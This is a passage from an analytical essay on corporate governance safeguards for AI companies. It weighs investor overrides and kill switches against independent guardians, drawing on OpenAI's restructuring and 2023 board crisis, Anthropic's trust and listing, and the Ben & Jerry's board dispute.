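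The 2006 paper also concluded that, with two possible needs, the best plan never requires "money burning", a deliberately wasteful cost. Ambrus and Egorov corrected this in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, showing that the best plan can include such a cost. The correction helps the case for a costly override, because much of the cost in the Larkfield example is waste.

Amador and colleagues observe that if an outsider could verify the saver's need, the saver could write it into a contract and avoid the temptation. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes world trade rules that let governments set tariffs as they like below an agreed cap but require them to verify their circumstances to go above it. An AI company could similarly allow discretion over minor departures from a rule and require outside proof for major ones.

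### How OpenAI changed without a planned exit

Founders who distrust all these devices could make the safeguard permanent and accept that it will sometimes do harm. Supporters of an override, whose main example is OpenAI, reply that a safeguard without one may change anyway, in a way that nobody designed.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Its directors soon realised that donations would not pay for their plans. According to Fried and Reiter, they created a for-profit business in 2019 so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The nonprofit kept control. Investors could earn only a set multiple of what they had put in, and any surplus would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also dropped the words about financial return from its mission statement.

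The cap on profits then became an obstacle too. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to remove it and to make the nonprofit a large shareholder without control. OpenAI seems to have done this at least partly under pressure from SoftBank, a Japanese investor that had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve the nonprofit's loss of control, and after talks with them OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025. In October, it completed a restructuring that removed the cap. The nonprofit kept control and held 26% of the business. The attorneys general also insisted that the nonprofit keep a safety committee that can halt a release even when the risk is within the company's own thresholds.

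Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that when OpenAI needed funds, nobody thought its for-profit arm was the best possible arrangement, but it was the best they could do under the constraints they had inherited. If the founders had planned a way to change the structure in 2015, they could have decided how the nonprofit might raise capital and which protections had to survive. Still, people who did not foresee the need for so much capital might not have written a useful provision for it.

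OpenAI's history can also support the opposite conclusion. The last restructuring took more than ten months from the announced plan to the final approval. Because OpenAI had no easy exit, the process took place largely in public and the company had to bargain with state officials. If its investors could have ended the nonprofit's control by a vote, the December plan would probably have gone through. Instead, OpenAI got only part of what it wanted. It removed the cap that stood in the way of funding, but the nonprofit kept its control.

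This reply is persuasive about 2025, but less so about 2019, when the nonprofit's own directors let investors in. It also depends on OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit, which gave the attorneys general a say. The bargain might also change. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the terms if the structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable valuation. A ten-month process may be acceptable for a change in financing, but it would be useless for the hospital fix.

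### Writing a trigger for AI

American courts already have a test for departing from a trust's terms, called equitable deviation. Broadly, a court may allow a departure if circumstances have changed in a way the trust's creator did not anticipate, and if following the terms would defeat or seriously impair the trust's purpose. Suppose a donor leaves money to a school and orders the trustees to invest it only in railway bonds. If the railways then fail, a court could let the trustees invest elsewhere while preserving the trust's purpose of funding the school.

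This test is much harder to meet than a change of circumstances, which is the only condition in Anthropic's stated reason for allowing the trustees' special share to end. Circumstances in AI change every month, so that condition alone would rule out very few overrides.

Larkfield's founders could adapt the courts' test to their ninety-day rule. The charter might allow a waiver for one model if an event the founders did not anticipate meant that waiting would expose the public to more harm than an early release. The hospital fix would qualify, since the break-ins are on record and an outside expert could check whether the new model still has the flaw. But if the only qualified laboratory closed, the rule would ban every new model indefinitely, which the founders never intended, and the waiver would not apply unless the delay itself endangered the public. The founders would need to add a clause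 for rules that become impossible to follow, because they can fail to foresee events when writing the waiver, just as they can when writing the original rule.

In a harder case, Larkfield's executives claim that the ninety-day rule is letting less careful companies take the lead, and that this defeats the mission. The claim should fail the first part of the test, because any founder of an AI company expects to have rivals. It is harder to dismiss under the second part. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believed that the company could lead on safety only if it led in technology and commerce. If that is true, falling behind would damage the mission. But to verify the claim, a judge would have to predict what several companies would do and how much harm their models would cause. Larkfield's founders could state that competition and lost revenue never count as unforeseen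 events. This would make the trigger much easier to apply, but it would exclude the rare case in which the executives were right.

A usable trigger therefore seems possible for a narrow rule, such as a testing period, whose purpose outsiders can check. A trigger for ending the guardians' power as a whole is much harder to write, because their purpose is so open-ended that a capable lawyer could argue that almost any change in the industry defeats it. Even for a narrow rule, somebody has to decide whether the triggering event has occurred, and a court could easily take longer than ninety days.

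## The case for an override when guardians fail

Guardians sometimes fail, even though they are an obvious choice to decide when a rule should give way, since they know the company and have no money at stake. A trustee can misread the mission, stop paying attention, or start serving the people the trust exists to restrain. If nobody can remove that trustee, the company and the public have to live with the results.

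Fried and Reiter make the most detailed case for an override when guardians fail. It builds on their doubts about guardians who answer only to themselves and who can't be rewarded with bonuses for serving an open-ended mission well.

Such guardians may give in to investors, but they may also be too bold. A guardian who bears none of the financial cost of a bold decision, and whom nobody can dismiss for it, may make one that loses investors a lot of money. The decision may not help the mission either, because the guardian can misjudge how others will respond. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when a decision harms both investors and the mission.

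Damage to the mission matters more to Fried and Reiter's argument than damage to investors, because guardians who cost investors money but advance the mission are doing what the founders appointed them to do. Fried and Reiter say that both kinds of damage occurred at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the only two companies they know of with fully insulated guardians.

### Ben & Jerry's from 2000 to 2022

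Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont ice-cream maker with a long history of political campaigning. The consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 for a reported $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to appoint only two of the board's eleven directors. The other nine were independent and chose their own successors, and a director could be removed only if a majority of the nine requested it.

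The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations.

For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008, which would count as a success for the guardians.

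The open conflict began over Israel. Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream there since the late 1980s, and also sold it in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022, because sales in occupied territory conflicted with its values. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law barred a company from refusing to sell in some places while selling in others, so leaving the territories meant leaving Israel. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the board publicly disowned the promise.

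Fried and Reiter doubt that this decision fell within the mission. The company's founding documents focused on matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to a growth hormone for cows, and described the mission as "nonpartisan".

Several American states with laws against boycotts of Israel sold their Unilever holdings, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled with him by handing over the whole Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew brand names. Zinger, whose contract as a licensee had been about to end, now owned the business and could sell there for as long as he liked.

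Fried and Reiter slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Without the announcement, Zinger would probably have renewed his licence and the sales would have continued. The directors did lose the chance to stop those sales later.

The directors also won concessions by suing Unilever in July 2022. Under the settlement, as amended in 2023, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and $2 million a year for at least ten years to a Palestinian almond collective. In 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had not kept its promises, which Unilever denied.

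### How much the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during this dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. They put the fall in July 2021 at almost $10 billion, or about 6% of a company then worth roughly $150 billion. But the news article they cite for that figure appeared on 22 July, three days after the licence announcement, and its headline attributes a weaker outlook on profit margins to rising commodity prices. They mention that Unilever's results were disappointing, but they do not try to separate the effect of the results from that of the dispute.

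Gioino gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, and reports that the shares had fallen by more than a fifth after half a year. A fifth of $150 billion would be $30 billion, so these figures must use different starting points or dates. A longer period also includes more unrelated news. In January 2022, investors learned that Unilever had tried and failed to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK.

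Alan Jope's resignation as Unilever's chief executive has a similar problem as evidence. Fried and Reiter list it among the events of the battle, but Reuters, in the headline they cite, attributed it to the "GSK debacle" and the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz did urge Jope to end the boycott. But he runs a fund that looks for badly performing companies, so he may have had other reasons to invest.

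By Gioino's count, the states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings. That is less than 1% of what Unilever was worth, and selling shares mostly changes who owns them. The costs that clearly came from the dispute are much smaller: at least $25 million promised in the settlement, plus legal fees. The dispute also took up a lot of executives' time.

If the dispute caused even a twentieth of the July drop, it cost Unilever's stockholders about $500 million, more than Unilever paid for Ben & Jerry's. A better estimate would compare Unilever's share price with those of similar companies over the three days before the results came out. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to believe the directors hurt investors, but not to put the damage in the billions.

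### What the new owner did to the board

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would spin off its ice-cream brands, and in December 2025 they became a separate company, Magnum. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever partly wanted to get away from the directors, and they say the spin-off permanently protects Unilever from them. But the protection is incomplete, because Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum, as Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

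Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's by-laws to limit independent directors to nine years, a step Unilever had not taken in 25 years. It counted the years they had already served, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Six of the eight board members had gone by early 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Only the parent company's two appointees were left. Magnum maintains that the directors became "ineligible" and that it did not remove them.

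The former directors challenged this in court. In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed large parts of their case, including claims that Magnum had tried to censor Ben & Jerry's. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that the judge let several claims about control of the company go ahead. It is therefore not yet settled whether Magnum had the power it used.

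In September, Magnum in turn accused Mittal of abusive conduct, of choosing friends for the board over independent candidates, and of channelling about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Mittal's lawyer called the accusations intimidation and said Unilever executives had dismissed such allegations as slander.

Ben & Jerry's has since appointed three new independent directors with experience in civil rights, free speech, and environmental and economic justice, according to Mirza's *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (2026). The company also plans to replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen says that the appointments were improper and that the brand has gone quiet. A spokesperson disputed this in Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), citing the brand's recent stands on immigration enforcement,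 refugees and voting rights and its criticism of the Trump administration.

Both may be partly right. The new directors may share many of their predecessors' views, and the company still campaigns. But the old independent directors did not choose them, and the new directors have seen what happened to the last people who defied the owner. In October, the founders were exploring a sale to employees, but Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

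Not everyone considers the original arrangement a failure. Before Magnum changed the by-laws, van den Hoek (2025) concluded in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that the board's formal control had been "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the mission and had worked far better than contractual promises. This judgement covers the years of the Israel dispute, which Fried and Reiter count as the failure. The mass departure has since made the judgement less convincing, but the safeguard still had some value, because it lasted 25 years under an owner who often disliked it.

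### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, starting a five-day crisis. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit business, had only a few minutes' warning.

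Investors and senior managers pressed the directors to take Altman back. The chief strategy officer told them they could not have a duty to let the company die. According to Fried and Reiter, one director replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission".

On 19 November, the directors appointed an interim chief executive from outside the company, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive.

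The board gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, three of the four directors who had dismissed him agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the more safety-minded people at OpenAI, later left to start competing companies.

The directors plainly put investors at risk, but it is harder to judge whether they also set back the mission. Fried told Gioino that the directors' attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it, since Altman stayed while the directors and researchers who cared most about safety left. But nobody has measured how safe OpenAI was before and after, and some of the researchers might have left anyway.

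The directors' motives are uncertain too. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety, perhaps just because they did not like him. If they dismissed him mainly because they thought he was misleading them, an ordinary board might have done the same, though it would probably have consulted its largest investor first.

### What two failures can show

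Two failures at two companies with fully insulated guardians are too small a sample to show how often such guardians fail. If half of all such companies ever had a crisis, two chosen at random would both have one a quarter of the time. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, though the paper does not name the dispute or the side that hired him.

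Anthropic's lack of a comparable crisis is weak evidence that its kill switch works. The company set up its trust in 2023, and the guardians at Ben & Jerry's avoided an open break for two decades without a kill switch. Fried and Reiter list other possible explanations, such as Anthropic's youth and the particular people in charge, and say they don't know which is right. They are still confident that the kill switch makes such a crisis much less likely. Their confidence must come from reasoning about deterrence, since the record is so short.

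In both failures, the guardians lost even though there was no formal override. Unilever gave away the business that the directors wanted to close, and OpenAI's employees threatened to walk out. If companies can already defeat reckless guardians by such means, they may not need an override.

These informal methods vary widely in speed and cost. OpenAI's employees needed less than a week, but Unilever took eleven months to reverse the licence decision. More than four years passed before Magnum forced the directors out, and the lawsuits continue. A formal vote might have avoided much of this delay and litigation.

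A kill switch held by investors might also have done more damage to the safeguard than the employees' revolt at OpenAI did. The revolt replaced most of the directors but left the nonprofit in control, so the attorneys general could insist in 2025 that it stay in control. If investors had held a kill switch during the revolt in November 2023, they might have ended the nonprofit's power altogether, with the enthusiastic support of employees who owned shares.

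The success of an employee revolt depends on who happens to have leverage. OpenAI's employees had leverage because Microsoft was ready to hire them. They would have had just as much if the directors had discovered a real and urgent danger, and the directors might still have lost.

Another reason Ben & Jerry's is a poor test of a kill switch is that Unilever owned all the stock. A supermajority requirement protects guardians because many stockholders have to agree, but Unilever could have used a kill switch whenever it liked, so the independent board would have been little more than an advisory committee.

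### Whether deterrence stops the right guardians

Fried and Reiter expect a kill switch to work mainly as a deterrent. Guardians who know that a supermajority can remove them will avoid decisions that the supermajority would strongly oppose. Fried told Gioino that guardians can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far."

The threat of an override has to discourage reckless decisions more than brave ones. Suppose Larkfield's trustees value their power over future models at 100 and believe that blocking a dangerous model now would be worth 30 to the mission. If they care only about the mission, they will block it as long as they think the chance of losing their power as a result is below 30%.

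Trustees who are wrong about the danger will do exactly the same sum, because they too believe that blocking the model is worth 30. The threat separates the two groups only if stockholders are more likely to remove the trustees who are wrong:

| Chance of removal if the trustees are right | Chance of removal if they are wrong | What the trustees do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | Block only the model that is really dangerous |
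| 60% | 60% | Block neither model |
| 10% | 10% | Block both models |

Under the first row, the trustees must also foresee how stockholders will react. This has the benefit of giving them a reason to test their evidence on other people before acting. OpenAI's directors surprised almost everyone in 2023, and might have learned a good deal by consulting others first.

Fried and Reiter give two reasons to expect something like the first row. They doubt that a supermajority would strongly oppose the guardians when humanity was actually at risk, and they think fear of criticism or government intervention might restrain even hostile investors. This is plausible when the danger is obvious, but guardians matter most when the evidence is disputed. Investors may then sincerely believe the trustees are overreacting, especially if delay is costing them money.

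The authors accept part of this objection. They write that a kill switch reduces the guardians' power to achieve their mission and would "substantially degrade" their ability to protect society. They also say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society. Their case for the kill switch is much stronger as advice to investors than as advice to the public.

An override also deters guardians only if it threatens something they want to keep. The OpenAI director who could accept the company's destruction was unlikely to worry about losing a board seat. Such a person might still worry about leaving the mission with no guardians at all, which is a risk with a kill switch but not with a power to dismiss one director.

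### Recklessness, inactivity and capture

Guardians can fail in at least three ways, and a vote by investors is a sensible remedy for only one of them.

Reckless guardians take drastic action on poor grounds. If this costs investors money, they have a strong reason to stop it, and they may see the damage sooner than anyone else. But recklessness can also be profitable. Trustees who approved a dangerous model because they had misunderstood the tests would also be reckless, and investors might welcome the decision.

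Inactive guardians may miss meetings, leave board seats empty or accept whatever the executives tell them. This rarely hurts investors, so few would organise a supermajority vote to get more active trustees. Ending the trust would be a senseless response, because it would make the inactivity permanent.

Captured guardians serve the interests they were appointed to restrain. Investors will not vote out guardians they have captured, and the existence of a kill switch may be what let them capture the guardians. Investors might act against guardians who had become too close to the chief executive, but only if that closeness was costing them money. Gioino writes that Altman selected OpenAI's current board. If that has made its directors too deferential to him, investors who like his plans have no reason to object.

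The difficulty remains at Anthropic, even though the founders now control the general vote. With that control, they could act more easily than outside investors could against trustees who obstruct them, but they have no obvious motive to act against trustees who defer to them too readily.

### Replacing the person and keeping the power

A company can remove a bad guardian without ending the safeguard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's have all used milder remedies like this, and trust law offers another. Each remedy works against only some failures.

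| Remedy | Reckless guardian | Inactive guardian | Guardian captured by investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year terms, with fellow trustees choosing who serves next | Works within a year if the others disagree with the guardian | Works if the others are paying attention | Works if the others remain independent |
| Removal by fellow guardians | Works at once on the same condition | Works on the same condition | Works on the same condition |
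| Removal by a court | Works for a serious breach, but slowly | Works for persistent neglect, if somebody asks | Works if somebody can prove it |
| A suit by long-term stockholders | Works if the guardian broke the trust's terms | Unlikely, because stockholders lose little | Unlikely, because stockholders benefit |

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so they can quietly drop a colleague without anyone having to prove misconduct. But they may have to wait up to a year to do so, and the short terms don't help if all the trustees make the same mistake.

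The Ben & Jerry's case shows how serious that last weakness is. A majority of its independent directors could ask for a colleague's removal at any time, but they supported Mittal's policy and later went to court alongside her. Guardians who pick their successors will tend to pick people who agree with them, and if Magnum is right that Mittal chose friends for the board, she also weakened the only internal check on her own position.

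Only the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could elect or remove board members, and in 2023 four of them used this power to remove Sam Altman. His removal started a crisis, though a power to remove fellow guardians can also end one.

Courts are better placed to deal with a group that has gone wrong together. In general, an American court can remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust or for persistent failure to do the job, and it can appoint a successor who owes nothing to the others. But it will be reluctant to remove someone merely for bad judgement. Anthropic's trustees would be especially hard to fault, because the purposes of their trust include the mission, stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other affected people. They could defend almost any decision as a reasonable balance of the three.

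Courts also usually act only when somebody brings a case. At Anthropic, the company and the stockholders who can enforce the trust would be keen to sue over recklessness that cost them money, but much less keen to complain that the trustees were too passive. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can apparently intervene if the Foundation keeps directors who act against the mission. Public officials have no stake in the company's profits, so they could in principle deal with all three failures. Fried and Reiter warn that these officials may lack the will, the means or the political influence to do it well.

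OpenAI also gives its investors a limited power to remove directors. Holders of two thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can dismiss up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in any twelve months. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned 27% of the company and other investors and employees owned 47%. If votes follow ownership, Microsoft would hold about 36% of the votes outside the Foundation, enough to block a dismissal but not to force one alone.

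Fried and Reiter think investors' power to remove directors is weak, since the Foundation chooses the replacements. That is a fair criticism if investors want a different policy. But the limit is an advantage for a company that wants to remove one reckless director without losing its safeguard, because investors can't choose the replacement or abolish the post. The larger defect is that most of these directors also sit on the Foundation's own board, and investors can't remove them from there. A dismissed director could therefore go on helping to choose the people who run the company.

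Magnum's changes at Ben & Jerry's resemble these milder remedies on paper. Magnum introduced term limits and a code of conduct, kept the independent board, and left the board's powers in the founding documents. But it wrote the new rules during a dispute with the people they disqualified, applied the term limit to past service, and gained a say in choosing successors. Founders who want a remedy that removes only the person would have to settle the grounds for removal and how to choose a successor before anyone knows whom the rules will affect. They could also give someone who owns no shares in the company the right to ask a court to remove a trustee, so that inactive and captured trustees would also risk removal.

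## The case for an override to reassure investors

Frontier AI costs far more than donations can cover. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. Founders who need outside capital on this scale have to persuade investors that guardians won't destroy the value of their investment. If they fail, they may have no company to pursue the mission. An override could help persuade investors, even if they never expect to use it.

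### How guardians affect the price of shares

Investors deal with most risks by paying less. Suppose Larkfield would be worth $100 billion without its trustees, but investors see a one-in-ten chance that the trustees will make a decision that destroys $60 billion of that value. Investors would then subtract $6 billion from their valuation. If a kill switch would make the trustees cautious enough to halve that chance, it would add $3 billion to the company's value on the day the founders write it.

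Guardians can also hinder a company when nothing goes wrong. Fried told Gioino that managers and investors at Anthropic need the agreement of the trust or its directors, and that in a fast-moving business this "can throw sand in the gears."

But a company can still raise money at a lower valuation. If Larkfield wants to raise $10 billion, investors who value the existing business at $97 billion will ask for about 9.3% of the enlarged company, while investors who value it at $94 billion will ask for about 9.6%. Larkfield gets its $10 billion either way, but the lower valuation leaves the existing owners with a slightly smaller share.

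Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If doubts about the trustees had lowered the offer price by 5%, the same number of new shares would have raised about $4 billion less. Anthropic could have absorbed that loss because it already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. The owners would have lost much more, since 5% of the whole company was worth about $75 billion. An override that raises the share price may therefore add more to the founders' wealth than to the mission's budget.

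The argument is more persuasive for a young company with little cash and few willing investors, because it may be unable to raise money at any price. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) listed the trust's status among the open questions about the company and warned that unclear answers could add 60 to 90 days to the regulator's review. A delay that long could put a start-up that is nearly out of money out of business, though Anthropic could withstand it.

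Anthropic was much closer to that position when it wrote its failsafe in 2023. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held most of it. This is consistent with the failsafe having reassured investors, but they might have invested just as much without it.

### What OpenAI's investors demanded

OpenAI provides the best evidence that investors will tie money to governance. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and according to press reports at the time, investors could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

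Investors had reason to object to both the cap on their profits and the nonprofit's control under OpenAI's old structure. A lower share price could compensate them for the risk that the nonprofit would use its control recklessly, but not for the cap. Under a tenfold cap, an investor who puts in $1 billion can get back at most $10 billion, however large a stake the $1 billion buys. That may be why investors insisted on a new structure.

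When OpenAI removed its profit cap in October 2025, investors still got no override, only a limited power to dismiss some directors. They kept investing at rising valuations. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI may not get that valuation, but the March figure already shows that investors will pay a great deal for a company whose guardians they cannot remove.

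Investors may have taken some comfort from the Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI. A decision that halved OpenAI's value would also halve the value of that stake. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, so investors might want more protection from them than from the Foundation.

### Founders who chose to have no guardians

Gioino reports that Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati started after leaving OpenAI, have no guardians. Both founders had seen firsthand how guardians could endanger a company. They may have concluded that investors would not fund a company with guardians, or would charge too much for the risk.

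Sutskever and Murati may also have wanted to keep control themselves. A founder who trusts her own judgement about safety has little reason to let trustees overrule it, whatever investors think. Anthropic had already publicly described an arrangement with guardians and a kill switch for investors, so both founders could have adopted one, but neither did. Their choices are therefore some evidence that guardians are unattractive, but they don't show that a kill switch would make guardians acceptable.

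### What Anthropic's buyers accepted

Anthropic's listing tested what public investors would accept. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). It also warned that the governance structure might lower the value of those shares, according to The Straits Times. Before the listing, Anthropic had asked its existing stockholders to approve a voting majority for the founders (The News International, *Anthropic IPO: Co-founders push for majority voting power*, 2026), so they also had to consider giving up influence.

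Investors still ordered many times more shares than were on offer, according to *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, then fell 8.5% as AI stocks in general declined. They closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

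Some investors did object. Lichtenberg notes that large funds have opposed unequal voting rights for years. The day before trading began, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* that researchers and investors were raising concerns about environmental, social and governance risks at the company.

These objections carried little weight because so many others wanted the shares. Khaleej Times describes banks and investors as having little choice but to accept the AI companies' terms. Anthropic could also become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, after 15 trading days. If it joins, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares, whatever their managers think of the trust.

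In a private sale, seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock without general voting rights. Their purchases are limited evidence that ordinary investors would accept such stock. Zinner explains that $12.5 billion replaced financing that Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised. Five of the seven also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, so they had commercial reasons to help it grow. Suppliers' contracts also give them rights that ordinary stockholders lack, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing.

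The listing also did not test a company with no override, if thezvi is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Public investors may expect people with so much at stake to restrain reckless trustees for them. OpenAI is the better example of investors accepting a company without an override.

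### Why valuations cannot settle the question

Anthropic's last private funding round before the listing valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). At the time, investors could still hope to supply the votes for the kill switch. Together with the other valuations, this figure allows two rough comparisons with OpenAI.

| Company and date | Valuation | Investors' power over the guardians |
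|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | Can dismiss up to a third of the business's directors, but not choose their successors |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | A supermajority can end the trust |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | About $1.4 trillion, reportedly sought | The same as in March |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting stock options and similar rights | Normally none without the founders' support |

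Comparing Anthropic's valuation with OpenAI's gives little evidence about governance, because the companies differed in so many other ways. A supporter of overrides could point out that Anthropic was worth 13% more than OpenAI when Anthropic's investors held a kill switch. An opponent could reply that Anthropic was still worth more after outside investors had lost most of their influence. But investors would pay a lot for growth like Anthropic's under almost any board. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

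An override could have a large effect in dollars that is still impossible to detect in the share price. A 5% discount on Anthropic's offer price would be about $4 a share. Among early analysts, Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 and Melius Research set a two-year target of $155, according to The Tech Portal. These figures measure different things, but the gap between them gives some idea of how uncertain the company's value is. The shares also fell by more than $4 in one day of trading.

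A better test would be a company that added or removed an override while its shares were publicly traded and little else was changing. Anthropic changed its structure before its shares had a public price, and it introduced the founders' majority at about the same time. Researchers have far more data on companies with unequal voting rights, but the data mostly concern founders who own a lot of stock rather than guardians who own none.

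The funding evidence counts against the claim that investors will refuse to back a leading AI company unless they can remove its guardians. But it comes from a period of intense demand. The same investors might insist on an override if the company were weaker or the market were in a slump, when founders would find it hardest to refuse.

### What investors need protection from

Investors who ask for an override may be worried about three different things. The first is expropriation, where the people in control take the company's value for themselves or their friends. The second is recklessness, where guardians destroy value without good grounds. The third is the mission itself, which can cost investors money because the guardians are doing their job well.

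| Investors' worry | Example at Larkfield | Narrower protection | What the protection misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expropriation | The trustees' directors license the best model to a friend's company for almost nothing | Duty of loyalty; veto over deals with insiders | Dealings that nobody discovers |
| Recklessness | The trustees' directors dismiss the chief executive overnight because of a rumour | Advance notice; supermajority board votes; vetoes over a few drastic transactions; exit rights | Foolish decisions that follow every procedure |
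| The mission | The trustees' directors hold back a dangerous model for a year while a rival takes the customers | None that leaves the guardians' power intact | The whole cost of the delay |

Ordinary company law already protects investors against much expropriation. Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for the company and its stockholders rather than for themselves. If they approve a deal that benefits them personally, stockholders can sue, and a court can examine whether the deal was fair. Investors can also negotiate a veto over the company's transactions with directors, trustees and their associates. Neither protection requires a power to end the trust, and the veto would not apply if trustees blocked a dangerous model.

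Fiduciary duties are less useful against recklessness, because courts rarely second-guess directors who informed themselves and had nothing to gain. Investors need specific terms in a contract or charter instead. They could ask for two days' notice and a written explanation before the board dismisses a chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Longer notice might have exposed weaknesses in the directors' plan, though it would also have given Microsoft time to organise against them.

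A company can also require broad agreement for drastic decisions. Gioino reports that some decisions at Anthropic already need a supermajority of the board. Investors could have a veto over a short list of transactions, such as selling the company or giving away its models. The list has to stay short because a broad veto, for example over any decision that costs more than $1 billion, would put investors in charge of safety. Even a veto over closing the company could conflict with the mission, since the mission might require closing it, and one OpenAI director was prepared to see that company destroyed.

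Exit rights let investors leave without taking control. The reported refund terms in OpenAI's 2024 round are one example. Another is staged funding, such as AMD's agreement to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reached agreed milestones, according to Zinner. Owners of listed shares can also sell them, but after a reckless decision the price will already have fallen, so a right to sell at a price agreed in advance protects investors better.

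Large exit rights can become an override in practice. Suppose Larkfield has $8 billion in cash, and its investors can reclaim $20 billion whenever the trustees block a model. Blocking a model would then bankrupt the company. The founders could avoid this by allowing refunds only when the trustees break an agreed procedure, for instance by giving no notice. Without power over the safeguard, investors can thus be protected from most expropriation and some recklessness, but not from trustees who follow the procedure and still make a terrible decision.

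Protecting investors from the mission itself is a different matter. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts stockholders in the near term, NDTV Profit reports. The company says it has already chosen not to develop image and video generation models so it could use its computing power for research and safety, according to The Straits Times. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure." Protecting investors from decisions like these means overriding the safeguard when it is working as intended, which requires power over the guardians or their rules.

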